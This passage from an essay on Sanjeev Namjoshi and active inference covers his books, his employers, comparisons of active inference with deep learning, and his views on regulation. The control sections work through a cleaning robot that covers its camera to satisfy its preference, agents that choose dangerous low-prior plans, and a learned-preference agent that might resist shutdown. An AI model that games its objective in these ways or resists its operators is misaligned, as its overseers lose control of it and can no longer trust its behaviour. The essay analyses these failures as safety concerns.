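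Namjoshi also told Green that, according to the theory, the brain literally calculates variational free energy. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the brain behaves as if it did. Friston's 2013 argument doesn't support the literal claim, which reasoning alone can't establish. Nor would the argument be affected if neuroscientists found that neurons calculate nothing of the kind.

If the principle is a priori, it should be judged as mathematics, by whether its proofs work. Daniel Friedman, president of the Active Inference Institute in 2023, has begun checking them with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. The institute describes his project as a public record of which claims about the principle a machine can check and which remain open.

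Usefulness is a reasonable test for the models built on the principle. For example, Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, has published an active inference model of how human drivers avoid collisions. If that model turned out to be wrong about drivers, its designers could change the drivers' assumed preferences and try again without giving up the principle. This flexibility helps in engineering, but it makes a good fit less impressive, so it matters whether a rival model fits better. According to a review quoted in the description of the Active Inference Institute's *ActInf GuestStream 073.1 ~ Lachlan Kent*, active inference models explain behaviour reasonably well, but researchers have not focused on comparing them formally with alternatives such as reinforcement learning. By Namjoshi's own standard, the case for active inference as a theory of behaviour is still incomplete.

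### The second book

The planned book on Bayesian mechanics returns to the questions in *Life as we know it*. It will cover Markov blankets in detail, along with the link between free energy in physics and in statistics. The physicist E. T. Jaynes was one of the first to connect the two fields, and Namjoshi plans to make that connection explicit. He also hopes that Bayesian mechanics will supply mathematical definitions of "complexity" and "self-organisation", which he thinks have so far been defined mostly in philosophical terms.

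This book will probably be harder to write, since Bayesian mechanics is much less settled than active inference. He already expects to need new editions as the field changes. In 2024 he said he would submit the manuscript the following year, but he was still writing it in August 2026.

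## VERSES AI, Noumenal Labs and his views on artificial agents

Namjoshi joined VERSES AI as a machine-learning engineer in December 2023, six months before the first draft of his textbook was due. His website describes his projects at KUNGFU.AI and Hypergiant, but for VERSES it gives only the date and job title, and it lists no papers from the company. His public work from that period was about the theory, and his *Talks and Podcasts* page lists three podcast recordings from January to March 2024.

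His move to Noumenal Labs is harder to date. Noumenal Labs introduced itself on Bluesky in January 2025, so he probably didn't join before then. Namjoshi's home page still named VERSES as his employer in September 2025. If that page and the publisher's biography of March 2026 were up to date, he moved between March and August 2026. But home pages are often out of date, and publishers collect author biographies well before a book comes out, so he may have moved in 2025.

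Noumenal Labs is a small company in Dallas, and Austin Startups reported that it had raised $1.4 million. Its first commercial project is an autonomous system for managing vegetation on Texas solar farms. The company also collects training data for robots through teleoperation, by recording people as they steer the robots remotely. Patrick Huembeli, an engineer who joined in 2025, says he is building "thermodynamic brains for robots" there. *Noumenal Labs White Paper* (Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader goal of machines that help people to understand the world as well as act in it.

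Namjoshi's projects at Noumenal are unknown, but the company's research overlaps with his planned second book. In March 2025 the company announced a paper by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead on detecting Markov blankets, a problem Namjoshi had saved for that book.

### The case for active inference

Namjoshi argued for active inference agents in the two long interviews of 2024. He was working for a company that builds its software on active inference, but he was fairly candid about the approach's limits.

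In much of reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. An active inference agent instead uses its current beliefs to compare whole sequences of actions, and compares them again when those beliefs change. It also scores plans partly on their epistemic value, the information they are expected to provide. Namjoshi told Machine Learning Street Talk that this information can be of several kinds. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen might open a cupboard to find the cups, which tells it about a hidden state. It might push a door to learn how stiff the hinges are, which improves a parameter of its model, or flick switches to learn which lamps they control, which changes the model's structure.

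He thinks this curiosity grew out of the need to keep variables such as blood sugar within bounds. A thermostat reacts only once the temperature has drifted, whereas an animal that can anticipate tomorrow's hunger does better by looking for food today, sometimes in places it doesn't know. Exploration is then a by-product of staying alive. But a reinforcement learning program with a model of its surroundings can also plan ahead.

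In *How Active Inference is Bridging Neuroscience and AI with Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi*, released in February 2024, Namjoshi also said that active inference looked far more efficient than deep learning and that he would bet on it in the long term. He speculated that an agent that learns how causes produce effects should need less data, and therefore less computing, than one that only recognises patterns. Someone who throws a ball, for example, knows that it will come down without working through the equations of motion.

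Knowing how variables depend on each other can reduce the data needed to learn their probabilities. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, so a complete table of their probabilities takes 1,023 numbers (the last one follows, because they add up to 1). If each variable depends only on the one before it, 19 numbers are enough: one for the first variable and two for each of the other nine. An agent built with this chain can learn the numbers from far fewer observations. An agent that also has to learn the chain from the data saves less, and one built with the wrong chain will keep making mistakes however much data it gets.

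This argument against deep learning is weaker than it looks, since neural networks don't store complete tables either. Namjoshi contrasted active inference's generative models with discriminative networks, which learn to sort inputs into categories. Green replied with the example of Sora, a video generator that OpenAI had just unveiled, which is both a deep neural network and generative. It had produced a video of two pirate ships fighting in a coffee cup, with convincing light and water, although nobody had programmed the physics of either.

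A generative model is also not automatically a causal one. In the example of the wet agent, the joint probability of rain and wetness was 0.27. This can be written as 0.3 × 0.9, the probability of rain times the probability of wetness given rain, or as 0.34 × 0.79, the probability of wetness times the probability of rain given wetness. The two versions fit the data equally well, but only the first runs from cause to effect. An agent that knows the direction can predict that pouring a bucket of water over its head won't cause rain. The wet agent's designer supplied that knowledge. To learn it on its own, the agent would have to experiment, for example by pouring water over itself and checking whether it rains.

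In October 2024 Namjoshi compared the state of active inference with that of deep learning around 2006. There were promising papers and some respectable comparisons with other methods, but the field had not yet taken off. Most active inference models were small because neuroscientists had built them for simple experiments, although some researchers had begun to scale them up with neural networks. His interviewer recalled that deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition came around 2011. On the same timetable, active inference would have its breakthrough around 2029, so it is too early to say that Namjoshi was wrong. The comparison is flattering, though, because plenty of other methods had promising papers in 2006 and never took off.

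### The evidence since 2024

Namjoshi told Green that active inference was "not there yet" and that its supporters still had to prove it was better than deep learning. VERSES has since produced AXIOM, an architecture that uses probabilistic beliefs and message passing, according to Eye On A.I.'s *Karl Friston* (2025). In message passing, each part of a model updates its belief using short summaries from the parts connected to it. Such a system can in principle learn from each observation as it arrives, whereas neural networks usually make many passes over a large dataset.

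AXIOM is therefore the kind of system Namjoshi had in mind, though there is no known evidence that he worked on it. Settling his bet would require comparing AXIOM with a well-tuned deep learning system on the same tasks and with the same amount of experience, preferably in a test run by someone outside VERSES.

A more recent study, *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (Hashash, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), does compare active inference with other methods, in a driving simulation. It starts from the problem that robots and cars meet situations their training didn't cover. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. Several of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and the company suspended its service.

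Their agent first learns to drive by reinforcement learning, and follows the resulting policy as long as events match its predictions. When its prediction error is large, it stops to reason with its model of the world, then treats the result as new evidence about what to do. Suppose a car has learned to wait at a dark traffic light with probability 0.9 and edge forward with probability 0.1, but its model now favours edging forward by a factor of 20. Multiplying 0.1 by 20 gives 2, against 0.9 for waiting, so the probability of edging forward rises to 2/(2 + 0.9), or about 0.69. The agent also updates its policy and its model, so that the next dark traffic light will surprise it less.

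Hashash and colleagues report that this agent coped better with unforeseen situations than Q-learning, which learns the value of each action without a model of the world, and Bayesian reinforcement learning, which does have a model. They also report that it improved the efficiency of inference by more than 36 per cent. This is some support for Namjoshi's claim that active inference adapts well, but it doesn't show that active inference can replace reinforcement learning, because the agent uses both. Namjoshi had told Green that active inference and deep learning were compatible.

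It also says little about how active inference compares with the best deep learning systems. Hashash and colleagues discuss several of these systems but report no tests against them. V-JEPA 2, from Meta, learns a model of the world mainly by watching video and can plan a robot's actions in places it has never seen. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can carry out new combinations of tasks that it learned separately. Hashash and colleagues object that V-JEPA 2 needs a lot of computation to plan each step and that π0.7 needs human help when a task is truly new. These may be real weaknesses, but both systems have abilities that Namjoshi presented in 2024 as reasons to look beyond deep learning. Active inference now has to outperform much stronger systems than it did then, and Hashash and colleagues, who include Friston, still describe it as underexplored in AI.

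### Keeping an agent under control

In October 2024, an interviewer at Machine Learning Street Talk put it to Namjoshi that if an agent chooses its own plans, its designer needs some way to stop it from choosing bad ones. The interviewer also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and suggested that steering an agent might destroy the flexibility that made it useful.

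Namjoshi answered that no agent can consider every possible course of action anyway. A designer can limit the options, add human knowledge, and shape the prior preferences so that the agent is very unlikely to pursue certain goals. The agent would still decide for itself within those limits.

Removing an option and making it unlikely are very different safeguards, however. In many active inference models, the probability of choosing a plan depends on a starting probability, E, as well as on its expected free energy:

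P(plan) ∝ E(plan) × e^(−G(plan))

Suppose a designer gives a dangerous plan a starting probability of one in a thousand and gives the rest to the only alternative. If the dangerous plan's expected free energy is 10 nats lower than the alternative's, the exponential multiplies its odds by about 22,000, and the agent chooses it about 96 per cent of the time. Deleting the plan would prevent this, but only if the designer had thought of that plan beforehand.

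Prior preferences have a similar weakness. Namjoshi prefers to speak of expected states rather than rewards, and he told Green that active inference has no cost functions as such, only a distribution that the agent tries to reach. Yet one can turn any ordinary reward, r, into a preference:

p(o | preferences) = e^(r(o)) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this choice, the part of expected free energy that concerns preferences is lowest for the plan with the highest expected reward. A designer who would have written the wrong reward can make the same mistake when writing the preferences.

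A designer who wants a clean room might give a cleaning robot a preference of 0.95 for seeing no dirt and 0.05 for seeing some. If the robot cleans, it expects to see no dirt with probability 0.8, which gives a score of 0.64 before any credit for information. If it covers its camera with a cloth, it will certainly see no dirt, and the score is 0.05. Lower scores are better, so the robot covers the camera. Credit for information doesn't change this choice, because a yes-or-no reading with those odds can provide at most 0.50 nats, which would lower the score for cleaning only to 0.14.

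The designer could give the robot a preference for a clean room instead of a clean view, so that covering the camera would achieve nothing. But the designer of a reinforcement learning program can make the same correction by rewarding the state of the room. Active inference does offer preferences that are easy to inspect, because they are explicit probabilities in the model.

### Agents that learn their own preferences

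Namjoshi distinguished these simple agents, whose designers specify everything, from what he called true active inference agents, which would learn their own goals and build their own models. He said the field was moving towards the second kind and that their behaviour was an open question. He mentioned the work of Noor Sajid, who has studied how agents can learn prior preferences, and warned that such agents can behave very strangely depending on their setup.

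A simple learning rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the wet agent from the first section has no fixed preference and comes to prefer whatever it experiences most. It starts with a count of one for dry and one for wet, then spends ten hours outdoors, eight of them wet. The counts are now three and nine, so it prefers wetness with a probability of 0.75. Under an awning, staying dry scores 1.39 and stepping into the rain scores 0.29. The agent chooses the lower score, so it goes out to get wet even if it has nothing to learn there. The rule would suit an animal that needs to be wet, such as a frog, but a designer who wanted a robot to stay dry would have to keep it indoors while it learned.

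Namjoshi's solution is to raise an agent somewhat like a child. Evolution gives a child some expectations, and parents and culture add others. Asked how he would build an agent that behaves well in Italy, he said he would teach it as Italians teach their children, through imitation and feedback. He described a toddler in Switzerland who greeted another child with a kiss on the cheek because she had seen her parents do it. An agent could also learn that people expect such a greeting, and then learn the exceptions.

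This is a plausible way to teach manners, which are too numerous and too dependent on context to write down. It is less reassuring for rare and dangerous situations, since an agent can't learn from feedback it has never had. A child also starts with preferences that make upbringing possible, such as wanting company and approval, and the designer of an artificial agent would have to supply equivalent ones.

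Namjoshi said that the free energy principle suggests agents of this kind would try to survive. Hashash and colleagues make survival their agent's general objective and treat driving as a narrower task within it. By survival they mean keeping prediction errors low in a changing world, and a car that does this may well be safer. But an agent built to stay in its preferred states could have a reason to resist its operator if those states don't include being switched off. If the agent learns its preferences for itself, its designer can't simply check them in advance.

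### Risk and regulation

Namjoshi's fullest known comments on risk and regulation also come from the October 2024 interview, when he was still at VERSES. His interviewer doubted that AI could threaten human survival, mainly because he thought current systems lacked agency. Namjoshi sees agency as a spectrum. He would call anything that can alter or control its surroundings an agent of some kind, with more complex agency if it can anticipate and plan. He judges the word "agent" by its usefulness, as he does other models.

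He thinks definitions will matter most in law. Lawmakers could mistakenly treat a machine as like a person, or fail to notice when one is. He hopes mathematics will make the terms more precise. His own definition is too broad to settle such cases, because even a thermostat controls its surroundings. A law that used it would still need a threshold along the spectrum, and choosing one is partly a moral question.

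Namjoshi said he was less worried about science-fiction scenarios than about people connecting autonomous systems to critical equipment and letting the systems make decisions that humans should be involved in, or about the systems falling into the wrong hands. He expected the push towards more agency to continue because industry would find it useful, and he worried that money and research were moving faster than the law. He thought it might take a serious incident before anyone learned how to regulate these systems properly.

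He doubted that companies would solve the problem by themselves, since their incentives don't encourage them to consider risk. He acknowledged the growing interest in AI safety and in explaining how models work, but wasn't sure whether companies' ethics committees were "just for show".

The interviewer also described people around the free energy principle who want little government and trust that good results will emerge from decentralised systems. Namjoshi could see why the principle might encourage this view, but he pointed out that evolution took a billion years and that many organisms died along the way. Civilisations have also destroyed themselves. He is right that the principle is no reason for comfort here, because it describes the systems that last and doesn't imply that any particular society will be one of them.

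Namjoshi placed himself near the political centre, slightly to the left. He wanted regulation that provided safeguards but left room for growth and didn't stop research, and he said that where to draw the line was outside his expertise. This is a reasonable general attitude, but it is compatible with very different laws. He didn't say, for example, whether a company should need a licence to train a powerful model or should have to let outsiders test it.

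He was similarly cautious about social media. Asked whether he would have regulated it if he could go back in time, he said some regulation would have been useful, but even well-meant rules might have led to something worse. He would like researchers to build models that predict a policy's effects before a government adopts it, so that a law that looks good on paper doesn't ruin the people it was supposed to help. He called this a pipe dream for now because it would need an enormous amount of accurate data.
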